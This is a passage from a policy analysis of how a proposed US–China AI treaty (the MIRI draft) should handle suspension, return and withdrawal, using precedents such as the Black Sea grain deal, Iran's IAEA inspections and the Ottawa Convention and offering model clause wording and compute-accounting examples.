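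The reply is not entirely right, because benefits from a package can also hold an agreement together after it takes effect. A state that cheats stands to lose them, and the companies that profit will lobby to preserve the agreement. It would also be unjust to let China accept a training limit in exchange for chips and then call its complaint about the missing chips unrelated. The North Korean agreement was damaged because a failure on the oil commitments could undo the nuclear ones.

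So the agreement should list any benefit that one party promised to win another's signature, and should provide a separate remedy if the party doesn't deliver it. That remedy should never be release from the training limits or from monitoring. WTO law has a model for this. In 2000, arbitrators allowed Ecuador to respond to the EU's banana import rules by suspending its protection of European copyrights and other intellectual property, because taxing European goods would have hurt Ecuador more than Europe. A similar right could let a country with few chips withhold something its rival values.

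### Model wording

Paragraph 1 of the model clause should refer to armed conflict or a public emergency "on territory that it administers". Four further paragraphs could then read:

9. A party may suspend an obligation because of another party's conduct only if that conduct breaches this agreement. The notice must name the provision. A dispute about any other matter is not a ground for suspension, and no party may make the settlement of such a dispute a condition of resuming performance.
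10. No party may withhold performance of this agreement in response to a wrong committed under any other agreement or rule of law. This does not prevent a party from responding to a breach of this agreement with trade measures or sanctions that international law otherwise allows.
11. Annex C lists every benefit, including any sale of AI chips, that a party has promised in return for another party's consent. A party that does not receive a listed benefit may complain to the panel, which must rule within 14 days. The panel may let it withhold benefits of equal value, but may not release it from the training limits or from monitoring.
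12. A restriction on exporting chips or chipmaking equipment, or on remote access to chips, is a breach of this agreement only if it violates Article VI or a promise in Annex C.

Paragraph 12 is the one China is most likely to reject, and Annex C is what it would get in exchange for accepting it. If the United States promises nothing in the annex, China has little reason to accept the paragraph or the annex. American negotiators may dislike the annex too, because listing a sale there would limit how Congress and later presidents could use export controls.

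A government could obey paragraph 9 on paper while letting officials say privately that ending the arms sales would resolve the matter. No wording can prevent that, but the suspension would still have to rest on a real breach and end on its stated date.

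## How a suspended party returns

The Vienna Convention contains very little on ending a suspension. Article 72 forbids acts that obstruct a return to full performance. Article 68 lets a state withdraw its notice before the suspension begins (FCDO 1980, the British government's copy of the convention). No article explains how to end a suspension already under way. A state could therefore resume an AI agreement with a one-line letter, without showing how it had used its chips in the meantime. The convention also sets no order or deadlines for the parties' actions.

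Under many treaties, a suspended party could return by sending a letter. In an AI agreement, the other parties would want to find every chip and learn about every model before they trusted the returning state again. That state would want to vote and buy chips again, so each side has a reason to wait for the other to go first.

### Russia's four-day absence from the grain deal

In July 2022 Russia and Ukraine signed matching agreements with Turkey and the United Nations that let ships carry grain out of three Ukrainian ports during the war. Teams from all four inspected the ships near Istanbul. On 29 October Russia suspended its participation indefinitely after drones attacked its fleet at Sevastopol. It alleged that some of the drones had used the protected shipping corridor.

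Ukraine, Turkey and the UN carried on without Russia. Twelve ships left Ukrainian ports on 31 October, and only UN and Turkish inspectors checked ships. Russia returned on 2 November, saying that Ukraine had guaranteed in writing not to use the corridor for military operations. Ukraine's foreign ministry said Ukraine had promised nothing new.

Ships had kept sailing without Russia, though shipowners and insurers were nervous, so Russia had less to gain by staying away. It had also asked for one specific assurance, which Ukraine could give while conceding almost nothing. An AI agreement can copy both conditions by letting its work continue without the suspended party and by limiting what that party may demand. Russia's return to the grain deal was also easier because its inspectors had missed only four days, which left almost nothing to reconstruct.

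The deal did not fully recover after Russia returned. Exports through the corridor fell from 4.2 million tonnes in October 2022 to 1.3 million in May 2023. Ukraine and the United States accused Russian inspectors of deliberately working slowly, which Russia denied. The deal also came up for renewal every 120 days, which gave Russia repeated chances to bargain. In 2023 Russia would agree to only 60 days at a time, and on 17 July it refused another extension, complaining that a parallel promise to help its own food and fertiliser exports had not produced results.

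### The Cairo terms and their sequel

Iran's attempt to restart nuclear inspections has gone much worse. After its nuclear sites were bombed in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law its president signed on 2 July. Observador's *Diretor da Agência de Energia Atómica saúda acordo com o Irão* (2025) reported that by early September inspectors had visited only one site since the strikes, the Bushehr power plant, where they watched a refuelling for two days in late August.

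On 9 September, in Cairo, IAEA head Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on what Grossi called "practical modalities to resume inspection activities in Iran", but they did not publish the text. Araghchi warned that any hostile act, including the return of the old UN sanctions, would end the agreed steps at once, according to Euronews (2025, in Arabic). On 28 August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom had already begun the 30-day process for restoring those sanctions, so the terms depended on three governments that had not signed them.

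Iran also required its Supreme National Security Council to approve any access, according to TRT World's *UN nuclear watchdog calls for implementation of new deal with Iran*. The head of its nuclear organisation, Mohammad Eslami, complained that the safeguards agreement did not provide for cooperation after an attack on nuclear sites. His complaint was reasonable, though the gap also suited Iran. The sanctions returned at the end of September. Inspectors visited some undamaged sites that autumn but none of the bombed enrichment plants. On 20 November, after the IAEA's board demanded an account of Iran's enriched uranium, Iran declared the Cairo terms over.

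Another war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit Iranian nuclear sites. In June the United States and Iran reached an interim deal. Iran would dilute its enriched uranium, the United States would waive sanctions, and the two would have 60 days to negotiate broader agreements. The Telegraph India's *‘This is going to happen’* reported Grossi as saying that the text, signed by both presidents, explicitly provided for IAEA supervision, and that inspections were "going to happen". He called the timing "important, but not essential".

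The two sides disagreed about timing. Iran insisted that its key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reported that Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit inspectors. Grossi thought the interim deal already required access.

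In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that Grossi, the agency's head, urged Iran at a council meeting in October to grant access immediately. By mid-November inspectors had still seen only Bushehr, and the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. The agency proposed "incremental steps" towards normal inspections, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring under public threats of attack. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reported that the agency's figure for Iran's most enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from June 2025, and that the agency does not know the exact location of one enrichment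 plant.

The bombing makes Iran an extreme case. A government returning after a dispute over chip sales would have less to fear, but the MIRI draft would still create a milder version of Iran's problem. A returning state would have to reveal where its chips are to a technical body that passes everything to Washington and Beijing, and Article XII allows military strikes on suspected superintelligence projects. The agreement should therefore protect a site from attack while inspectors have full access to it.

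### The order of steps

The returning party should move first, because only it knows what it did during the suspension. The other parties should then have to respond on fixed dates, so they cannot collect its information and give nothing back. Each step in the sequence below restores something to the returning party, so it has a reason to continue.

| Step | What the returning party does | Who certifies it, and by when | What the party gets |
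|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Confirms the date of return and names a responsible official | The technical body acknowledges it within 24 hours | An inspection team ready to start |
| Declaration | Submits a new chip register, all chip transfers, and all training runs above 10^22 FLOP | The technical body checks that it is complete within 3 days | Its place in technical meetings |
| Reconciliation | Opens its sales, repair and electricity records | The technical body reports by day 14 | Chip sales, in proportion to the missing chips that the inspectors explain |
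| Inspections | Admits inspectors to any site within 24 hours | The technical body reports by day 30 | Approval for larger training runs, once the body issues its certificate |
| Restored rights | Performs all its obligations | The three-expert panel settles any dispute by day 45 | Its vote in the Executive Council |

These inspections should not count towards the MIRI draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year. Otherwise a state could use up the allowance on minor suspicions and then return from a suspension with no more visits due.

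The certificate needs to be exempt from vetoes in the Executive Council. Otherwise, the United States could keep China suspended indefinitely, or China could block a finding that its own chips were missing. A returning party regains its vote last because it could use the vote to obstruct the checks. But a rival might then prolong the checks to delay the vote's return. If the panel has not found by day 45 that the party withheld something, the party should regain its vote even if the technical body has not finished. The party would still need the certificate before it could get approval for training.

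A state that suspended because another party broke the agreement may resent having to act first. If the United States hid a training run and China stopped filing reports in response, it seems unfair that China should have to explain itself. China should still file its reports when its suspension ends, because it loses little by doing so and the other parties need them whoever was at fault. The panel should examine the American violation on its own schedule, and China could continue to withhold chipmaking materials or other trade until the United States corrected the violation.

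### A thousand missing chips

Suppose that a state stops reporting for 60 days. Its last register listed 40,000 H100-equivalents, and when it returns, inspectors find 39,000. Each H100-equivalent can perform about 8.5 × 10^19 operations in a day at its full rated speed, so the most the missing chips could have done is:

1,000 chips × 60 days × 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP ≈ 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP

That is five times the MIRI draft's limit for training a new model and about 50 times its limit for further training of an existing one. The figure is an upper bound under the draft's own assumptions about speed, and the chips might have sat unused in a warehouse for all 60 days.

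Inspectors can lower the bound by accounting for the chips' time, to show that too little unexplained chip time remains for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. In this example, the state starts with 60,000 unexplained chip-days (1,000 chips for 60 days). It has to explain about 80 percent of them, leaving at most about 11,700, to get below the 10^24 ceiling, and 98 percent, leaving at most about 1,170, to get below 10^23.

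The numbers in the table below are invented, but they show the kind of evidence that would help.

| Evidence | Chip-days still unexplained | Upper bound (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 60,000 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| 300 broken chips turn up in a store that inspectors had sealed before the suspension | 42,000 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 250 chips were sold abroad, and the buyer's country has had them on its register since day 10 | 29,500 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
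| 350 chips are in a new building that had no electricity until day 45 | 13,750 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Inspectors rerun a sample of those 350 chips' logged work, and accept 4,500 of their 5,250 chip-days | 9,250 | 7.9 × 10^23 |

The draft treats broken chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, so a state that stored them carelessly could appear to be hiding them. The foreign sale accounts for the chips only after the buyer registered them, since the seller could have used them for the first ten days. The unexplained chip-days are 2,500 from the sale, 750 from the new building, and 6,000 from 100 chips that nobody has found.

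The inspectors could now certify that the missing chips did not train a new model past the ceiling, but not that nobody had used them to train an existing model past 10^23 FLOP. An honest state with poor records might never have enough evidence for the second finding. The certificate should therefore state, as a number, the most training that inspectors cannot rule out, and the panel should decide how to respond, such as with closer monitoring or a reduced allowance of new chips. A pass-or-fail certificate would either shut out honest states or force inspectors to claim more than they know.

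The bound also keeps growing, because the 100 missing chips could add 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP every day. After about 25 more days the bound would pass the ceiling again, so the search has to continue after the state gets its other rights back.

The value of this evidence depends on who holds it. A government could forge its own repair logs more easily than it could alter a manufacturer's sales records or another country's register. Scher and colleagues rate sales tracking and inspections as very useful for finding clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents, but they count on electricity monitoring only at 10,000 or more. A thousand H100s use about as much power as a thousand American homes, which is easy to miss from outside. In the example, electricity records help only because inspectors already know which building to ask about.

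Finding the missing chips in several small groups would not lower the bound, because, as Scher and Thiergart warn, small and medium-sized sites could share one large training run. Reconciliation compares chips against the last register, so it cannot detect chips that the state never declared. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Reconciliation therefore has to be combined with the search for undeclared chips.

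The bound also depends on when inspectors last verified the count. If that was 30 days before the suspension, the chips could have been missing for 90 days, and the bound would be 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A recount during the model clause's 14 days of notice would avoid this. The example also assumes that monitoring continued at the declared sites. If nobody had watched any of the 40,000 chips, the bound would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, two hundred times the ceiling, and no plausible set of records would bring it down far enough.

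### Models trained during the gap

A state that builds too many missiles can dismantle them in front of inspectors, but deleting an AI model would not prove that no copies remain, because a model is a file that its owner can copy in hours. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each and fit on a portable drive.

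Article IV of the MIRI draft requires a party that discovers an over-limit run to report it and stop it, but does not specify what happens to a model the run has already produced. There are four main choices for handling such a model.

**Deletion** takes the model away from a state that admits having it, so states have a strong reason not to admit it. Inspectors can watch an operator erase the known copies, but not copies they don't know about.

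**Sealed storage** keeps an encrypted copy of the model under the inspectorate's control, with the key divided among several parties so that no government can open it alone. The state might still be able to use the model if the limits ever rise. Inspectors could also use the sealed copy to recognise a hidden duplicate later by comparing how the two behave, which would be impossible after deletion. But a sealed model could be stolen, and its owner would have a lasting reason to lobby for its release.

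**Evaluation** lets the state keep a model that passes safety tests. The draft's Article XIII already allows the technical body to test models from declared runs within the limits. According to Scher and Thiergart, the main difficulties are ensuring that inspectors test the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and having tests that work. Chips with protected areas that run only jointly approved code could help with the first two, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined state. The tests are still immature, and a state that anticipates them could train a model to do badly on them.

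Amnesty lets the state keep the model without penalty. It would produce the most honest declarations, but it would also encourage states to suspend so that they could get a prohibited model.

A simple calculation illustrates the conflict between these effects. Say the model is worth 10 to the state, and inspectors have a 30 percent chance of finding it if the state hides it. A state that gets caught loses the model and faces a penalty, so hiding is worth 7 minus 30 percent of the penalty. The third column in the table gives the penalty above which declaring the model is better. The values for sealed storage and evaluation are guesses, and the value for evaluation assumes a 60 percent chance of passing the tests.

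| Treatment of a declared model | What the state keeps | Penalty needed for honesty | Effect on the decision to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0 | 23 | No reward for training during a suspension |
| Sealed storage | 3 | 13 | A small reward |
| Evaluation | 6 | 3 | A large reward if the state expects to pass |
| Amnesty | 10 | None | The full reward |

Any rule that makes a returning state more willing to declare a model also makes it more tempting to train one while suspended. A drafter can reduce this conflict by waiving the penalty for a state that declares an over-limit model but requiring it to put the model in sealed storage. A state that hid such a model would face a penalty well above 13. The other losses from suspending, such as the lost vote and the halt to larger lawful runs, would have to outweigh the 3 that the sealed model is still worth.

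Smaller models can be treated more leniently. Models from runs below 10^22 FLOP need no action. The model clause bans larger runs during a suspension, but inspectors might have approved a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in normal times, so its owner could keep the model if it passed evaluation.

None of these treatments deals well with a copy that has already left the data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping model files inside a secured data centre and monitoring it closely. Sensors that record how much data leaves a site during a suspension could show whether a file the size of a large model might have got out, which would probably be more useful than witnessing a deletion afterwards. People could still carry a drive out of the building, so the inspectorate would also have to check the exits.

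### How long a suspension may last

Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty lasted nearly sixteen years because nothing brought it to an end. A drafter can prevent such an open-ended suspension in three ways.

The simplest way for a suspended party to return is for the suspension to lapse automatically. From that day, a party that still does not perform is in violation, and nobody has to call a meeting or accuse anyone. The draft already uses automatic expiry for urgent changes to its training limits. The head of the technical body can make these changes immediately, but they expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them. But a war or emergency can outlast any date chosen in advance. A government still under attack when a 180-day suspension ended would be in violation the next day, and might decide that it had nothing more to lose by committing more serious violations.

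Renewal by vote is more flexible, and it requires the suspended party to explain again why it needs the suspension. But if the suspension continues until the Executive Council votes to end it, a founder that has suspended can use its veto to stay out for years. If the suspension ends unless the council votes to extend it, the other founder can block an extension for a country that really is at war. Renewal can also become routine. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. It can also give a party a chance to bargain, as when Russia used each renewal of the grain deal to ask for more.

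Converting a long suspension into withdrawal would stop a state from remaining a party for years while ignoring its duties, and the other parties would know whom they could still rely on. This rule would suit an agreement whose members had strong reasons to stay. But a state that wanted to leave could wait for the deadline to pass instead of announcing and justifying a withdrawal. A rival could also delay inspections until the deadline passed, expelling a state that was trying to return. Under the MIRI draft, a withdrawing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters, which a government at war would almost certainly refuse to do.

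Automatic lapse is the best of these for an AI agreement, with the one extension the model clause lets its expert panel grant. The panel has no vote to trade and can check whether the war is still going on. Lapse is harsh on a state with a long emergency, but the model clause never lets that state suspend the training ceiling or monitoring, so it would mainly have to resume filing reports and giving notices. The time the technical body takes to check a returning party should not count against that party if it has submitted its declaration and opened its sites.

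### Model wording

Five more paragraphs in the model clause could cover the return:

13. On the day a suspension ends, the party must submit a new chip register and list every chip transfer, every training run above 10^22 FLOP and every resulting model since its last register. It must admit inspectors to any site within 24 hours.
14. Within 30 days the technical body must certify how many operations the party's unexplained chips could have performed. No member of the Executive Council may veto the certificate. The panel must settle any dispute within 15 days.
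15. Other parties must lift their responses in step with the technical body's findings. The party regains its vote after 45 days unless the panel finds that it withheld information.
16. A party that declares a model trained above the limits of Article IV must place every copy under the technical body's seal, and incurs no penalty for the run. Concealing such a model is a serious violation.
17. No party may take protective action against a site to which inspectors have full access, unless they report a prohibited activity there and the party does not stop it at once. Failure to return on time is a violation and does not count as withdrawal.

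Washington and Beijing would probably object most to the limit on protective action, because each would want to keep the option of striking first. The exception lets them act if inspectors find a prohibited run that the host refuses to stop. Without the limit, a government that expected an attack would have good reason to keep its data centres closed to inspectors, as Iran has done with its enrichment plants.

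## How rules on suspension differ from rules against withdrawal

Under the model clause, a party that fails to return from a suspension violates the agreement but remains a party to it. Withdrawal is a separate act, and drafters have usually paid more attention to it. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found that 70 percent of the international agreements in her sample had a withdrawal provision, while only 19 percent had an escape clause.

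Withdrawal rules apply when a state openly ends its membership, and they try to delay the exit, discourage it or make it burdensome. Suspension rules deal with a state that remains a party, keeps some of its rights and may never leave. The table compares the MIRI draft's withdrawal article with the model suspension clause.

| | Withdrawal under the MIRI draft | Suspension under the model clause |
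|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Extraordinary events, as the leaving state judges them | Another party's breach, armed conflict or a public emergency, as a panel confirms |
| Notice | 12 months | 14 days, or 24 hours after the fact if the state is under attack |
| Duties that continue | All of them until exit, plus giving up large chip clusters | Training limits, monitoring and everything else outside Annex A |
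| Rights kept | All of them until exit, including a founder's veto, and none afterwards | Membership and information, but no vote and no larger training runs |
| Remedies for the others | Supervising the removal of chips, then sanctions or protective actions | Responses matched to the breach, which end when the party resumes |
| End point | A permanent exit, unless the state joins again | A return within 180 days at most, or a violation |

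### What a notice period can do

Treaties differ widely in how hard they make it to leave. Huikuri (2023) gives three examples. A member can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time. The Paris Agreement on climate change did not let any state start withdrawing during its first three years. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investors, still covers existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves.

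A long notice period mainly protects the states that stay. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the usual theory that a government joins more readily if it knows that it can leave and that the others cannot leave suddenly to take advantage of it. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, cites Koremenos's finding that long notice periods are more common in treaties with an enforcement problem, where each party could gain by cheating while the others comply. A limit on AI training has that problem if governments believe a more powerful model would give them an advantage.

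A notice period also gives people inside a country time to reverse a decision to withdraw. Burundi, South Africa and the Gambia all gave notice in 2016 that they would leave the International Criminal Court, which requires a year's notice. A South African court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval, and the Gambia elected a new president. Both countries revoked their notices, and only Burundi left.

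Rules against withdrawal do not keep a state performing its obligations during the notice period. In June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the three-year bar on giving notice and the one-year notice period kept it formally a party until 4 November 2020. Joe Biden took office soon afterwards, so the country was outside for only 107 days, as the drafters might have hoped. But Trump had also announced in 2017 that the United States would stop implementing the agreement that same day, and it stopped paying into the UN's Green Climate Fund.

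### Two proposals for leaving an AI agreement

Article XV of the MIRI draft is meant to ensure that a state gains nothing by withdrawing. During the 12-month notice period, the state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must remove its advanced chipmaking equipment and every covered chip cluster (any cluster large enough to need declaring) from its territory, or make them permanently unusable. The parties can still take protective actions against the state after it leaves.

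Scher and colleagues chose the Outer Space Treaty's 12-month notice period for withdrawal over the Chemical Weapons Convention's 90 days because inspectors need time to supervise the removal. They say their conditions go beyond those in any withdrawal clause they readily found. They worry that one departure would lead others to leave and race.

The article has two gaps that matter even if every state acts in good faith. First, it sets no schedule, so a state could leave all of its chips running until the last month. Second, the Executive Council must approve where the chips go. A founder remains a party throughout its notice period, and the draft does not take away its vote, so the United States or China could veto every proposed destination for its own chips. The earlier version on the If Anyone Builds It website was better because it left that approval to the inspectorate.

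Besides renewable chip licences, Scher and colleagues describe two stronger barriers that they left out of the text. American and Chinese officials could install shut-off switches in each other's clusters, so either country could permanently disable the other's chips. Or the parties could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the equipment if its owner left the agreement.

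A permanent shut-off switch suits a withdrawal much better than a suspension. During a dispute over late reports, each government would fear that the other might use its switch first, and neither could reverse the damage. A lapsed licence stops the chips without destroying them, so it could serve in both cases. Data centres in third countries would also work for both, since the host could cut the power and restore it later. But the host would gain great influence, and neither the United States nor China is likely to put its military computing abroad.

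Finke recommends only four months' notice because he is worried about a different danger, that a state outside the agreement has just acquired enough chips to train at the agreed limit and is starting to build the facilities. The parties should have time to withdraw and stay ahead of it. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Finke gives 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre and about four months as the fastest actual time for a frontier data centre. The second figure matches the 122 days that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported for the first phase of its Colossus site in Memphis in 2024.

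Finke adds that four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods among the 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010), so about 24 of them would have a shorter one. This suggests governments would not find four months strange, but it is weak evidence that four months is right, because few treaties regulate anything that changes as fast as AI. Finke's survey of comparable treaties mistakenly lists six months' notice for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three.

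Scher and colleagues' proposal needs a notice period at least as long as it takes to find and remove a country's chips, while Finke's needs one no longer than an outside state takes to catch up. If removing the chips takes eight months and an outside state can build a data centre in four, no notice period satisfies both.

The MIRI draft avoids the conflict by keeping chips away from states that do not join, but Finke says his estimate assumes the parties have no reliable way to do this. It also assumes a fairly high limit, about what one American data centre now contributes to a leading training run. A state would need only 1,000 H100s to reach the lower MIRI ceiling in 12 days, and it could probably install them in an existing building within weeks, so Finke's method would give a notice period shorter than four months.

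The numbers reflect a disagreement about whether a state should ever leave in order to resume training. Finke's withdrawal clause is meant to let a party do this when an outsider threatens to overtake it. Scher and colleagues expect a race to have no winner, so their clause takes away the departing state's means of racing. If they are right about the danger, their clause is better, but a government is less likely to obey it than Finke's.

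### Stopping on the first day

A state that wanted to escape the MIRI draft would have little reason to use its withdrawal article. Withdrawing would take a year, and the state would lose all its large clusters. Claiming a right to suspend under the Vienna Convention would require at most three months' notice before it stopped performing, and the state would keep its chips, its council seat and its veto. It could suspend on the day it gave notice of withdrawal, or never give notice of withdrawal. Stricter withdrawal terms would make suspension more attractive as long as the draft left suspension undefined.

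The notice period would then protect nobody. If a state ended inspections on the first day, a site with 100,000 H100s working at full rated speed could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations before the 12 months were over, roughly 3,000 times the draft's ceiling. Over Finke's four months it could still perform about 1,000 times the ceiling, so changing the length of the period would make little difference.

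The model clause prevents most of this on paper, because no party may suspend the training limits or the monitoring. The remaining question is whether a party that has given notice of withdrawal should be able to suspend the smaller duties in Annex A, such as updating its chip register or attending meetings. The other parties could normally tolerate a missed update, but during a withdrawal the technical body has to find every cluster before the state leaves, and a missing update might hide chips that the state plans to keep. A departing state also has less reason than usual to protect its reputation with the other parties.

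The agreement should bar a party from starting a suspension once it has given notice of withdrawal. The bar needs one exception, for a state that comes under armed attack during the notice period. A state that is leaving because another party cheated may think the bar unfair, but it can still take its complaint to the panel, and its withdrawal will take effect at the end of the notice period anyway.

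A state's notice of withdrawal does not by itself entitle the other states to stop dealing with it. They need its inspectors to see that they are still complying, or the departing state will have a reason to speed up its own preparations. They could reasonably stop selling it chips and chipmaking equipment on the day it gives notice, since it would soon have to hand them over anyway.

### North Korea's paused notice

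North Korea has already exploited the question of whether time in suspension should count towards notice. It gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, after inspectors had caught it concealing work on plutonium, as Ford recounts in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*. According to Bunn and Timerbaev, it did not offer to admit inspectors during the three months of notice. That June, in a joint statement with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

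North Korea then claimed a special status, neither fully bound by the treaty nor outside it, and used that claim to resist full inspections. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the arrangement as a ten-year "moratorium" on the withdrawal. North Korea revoked the moratorium on 10 January 2003, claiming that it owed only one more day's notice.

Article 68 of the Vienna Convention covers revoking a notice but not pausing one. The other parties could therefore argue that North Korea had in effect revoked its notice in 1993 and had to give a new three months' notice, which would run until 10 April 2003. North Korea could reply that it had never used the word "revoke" and that nobody had made it choose. The treaty has no rule that settles this.

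A fresh notice would probably not have kept North Korea bound by the treaty. It had already expelled the inspectors, and the UN Security Council discussed the case on 9 April 2003, one day before the full three months would have ended, without adopting anything. But North Korea's duties would at least have been clear during those three months. The gap would be more dangerous in an AI agreement. A government could give notice, pause it after 11 months in return for a concession, and then keep the right to leave with a month's warning for as long as it liked. The other parties would have to plan around a one-month notice period that they had never accepted.

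A simple remedy is to let a party revoke its withdrawal notice but not pause it, and to have any later notice restart the full notice period. Revocation also has to be attractive, and the MIRI draft's order that chips become "permanently inoperable" works against that, because a state that changed its mind in the tenth month would already have destroyed its own data centres. A withdrawing state should first have to switch off and seal its clusters in stages, starting with the largest sites, and remove or destroy them only at the end.

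Time in suspension should not count toward the notice period either. Suppose a state gives 12 months' notice on 1 January 2030, comes under attack in March and lawfully suspends its register updates for 90 days. If the notice period keeps running during the suspension, the state leaves on 1 January 2031, and inspectors have had only nine months of full cooperation. If the period pauses, the state leaves on 1 April 2031. The same rule has to apply to a state that refuses monitoring, because otherwise a violation would bring a faster exit than a lawful suspension.

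### Ukraine and the landmine convention

Pausing the notice period for withdrawal can also keep a state in a treaty it wants to leave. The clearest test of such a rule is the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty that bans antipersonnel landmines. Article 20 lets a party leave on six months' notice, but a party engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end remains bound until the conflict is over. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a similar rule with 12 months' notice, as Finke points out, though no party has tried to leave that treaty.

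Ukraine ratified the Ottawa Convention in 2005. On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawing from it, but a withdrawal could not have taken effect while the war with Russia continued. In July Ukraine notified the United Nations that it was suspending the convention's operation instead.

Ukraine's main reason was that Russia has never joined the convention and has used these mines on a huge scale since 2022, which put Ukrainian troops at a disadvantage. Ukraine also cited its right to self-defense and argued that it could not have foreseen such circumstances when it joined. That last argument is close to the Vienna Convention's ground of a fundamental change of circumstances.

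Several other parties objected, as did the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition that had pressed for the treaty. They argued that the convention has no provision for suspension and that its ban applies "under any circumstances", which must include war. Article 20 strengthens their case, because the drafters wrote a rule for a party that wanted to leave during a war, so it is hard to call war a change that the parties had not foreseen. Critics also feared that a ban on a battlefield weapon would mean little if states could set it aside whenever they were fighting. Ukraine still has a strong practical complaint, because the rule held it to a ban that its invader had never accepted.

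Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland also decided in 2025 to leave the convention because of the threat from Russia. They were at peace, so they gave notice, waited six months and were out by late February 2026. None of them needed to suspend, whereas Ukraine suspended because it could not leave while at war.

This is good evidence, though not proof, that barring withdrawal leads states to suspend instead. Ukraine was also the only one of the six under attack, and it might not have waited even six months for the right to use mines. The United States had agreed to supply it with antipersonnel mines in November 2024, before either decision. So the convention's wartime rule may have had more effect on what Ukraine called its action than on what it did.

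Allowing withdrawal does not prevent suspension. Russia could have withdrawn from both the CFE Treaty and New START on notice, but it suspended its participation instead. Drafters should therefore expect suspensions whether or not an agreement allows withdrawal, and more of them if it does not.

The MIRI draft does not bar withdrawal in wartime, but its requirement to give up the chips could easily have the same effect, since a government at war would refuse and Article XV offers no other lawful way out. Ukraine's situation also exposes a gap in the model clause, which allows suspension over another state's conduct only when a party breaches the agreement. A dangerous training run by a state outside the agreement would not qualify. I think this limit is right, for the same reason that a party should not answer a rival's run with its own. But governments facing such a state would feel much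 as Ukraine did, and they need another response, such as jointly refusing to supply it with chips. If many capable states stay outside, the drafters should probably accept a notice period closer to Finke's.

For the same reason, the rule that stops the clock needs a limit. Ukraine cannot end the war by itself, while a state that has shut out inspectors can let them back in whenever it likes. Lawful suspensions should therefore add no more than 180 days to the notice period, but a refusal of monitoring should stop the clock for as long as it lasts. The model clause could include these rules as four paragraphs:

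18. A party that has given notice of withdrawal may not begin a suspension, except after an armed attack on territory that it administers. It has no vote on any decision about its withdrawal.
19. The notice period does not run while the party is suspended or refuses monitoring. Lawful suspensions may add no more than 180 days to it in total.
20. A party may revoke its notice but may not pause it. Any later notice begins a new period.
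21. During the notice period the party must switch off and seal its covered chips in four equal stages, beginning with the largest sites. It must remove or destroy them before the withdrawal takes effect.

Paragraph 21 would be the hardest for a government to accept, and the United States and China would probably both refuse it in its present form. The other three place much lighter demands on a state that intends to stay in the agreement. A state that withdraws remains responsible for violations it committed before its exit took effect (Helfer 2010, *Exiting Custom*), so a party that had used a suspension to train a prohibited model could not escape a claim by leaving.

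### What to ask for first

Most drafters will not get everything they want. An official from a smaller country, or a negotiator whose government is only half convinced, might be able to insist on one or two provisions. In *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, Meyer (2010) argues that a state that expects to become more powerful gives up a chance to use its future strength to get better terms if it agrees to high exit costs.

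That makes strict withdrawal rules hard to obtain in an AI agreement. China may expect to overcome its shortage of chips, and the United States may expect its lead to grow. Both would then resist a clause that held them to today's terms. Suspension rules are less restrictive because each government remains free to leave. They limit only what a party may do while it is a member, and governments accept such limits whenever they sign a treaty.

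For an agreement centred on the United States and China, a drafter should usually focus limited influence on the suspension rules. The two countries have broken off cooperation many times without formally withdrawing, and each has strong reasons to stay in an agreement that lets it watch the other. The most valuable provision is the ban on suspending monitoring. The rules against pausing a notice or counting time in suspension come next, because they burden a government so little that it would have trouble justifying a refusal.

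Withdrawal rules deserve priority when a state could gain more by joining and then leaving than by staying. The clearest example is a country that builds up a chip industry as a member and then leaves. A ban on suspending monitoring would not stop this, because the country could comply fully until it left. In that case, the drafter should ask for the return or removal of the chips and equipment. Suppliers can make this a condition of sale even if the country is reluctant to accept it in the treaty.

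Withdrawal rules are also the better choice if the great powers refuse any outside panel. Each power would then judge its own grounds for suspension, so limits on those grounds would do little to restrain it. Compliance with withdrawal rules could still be checked, because anyone can read the date on a notice and inspectors can count the chips that leave.

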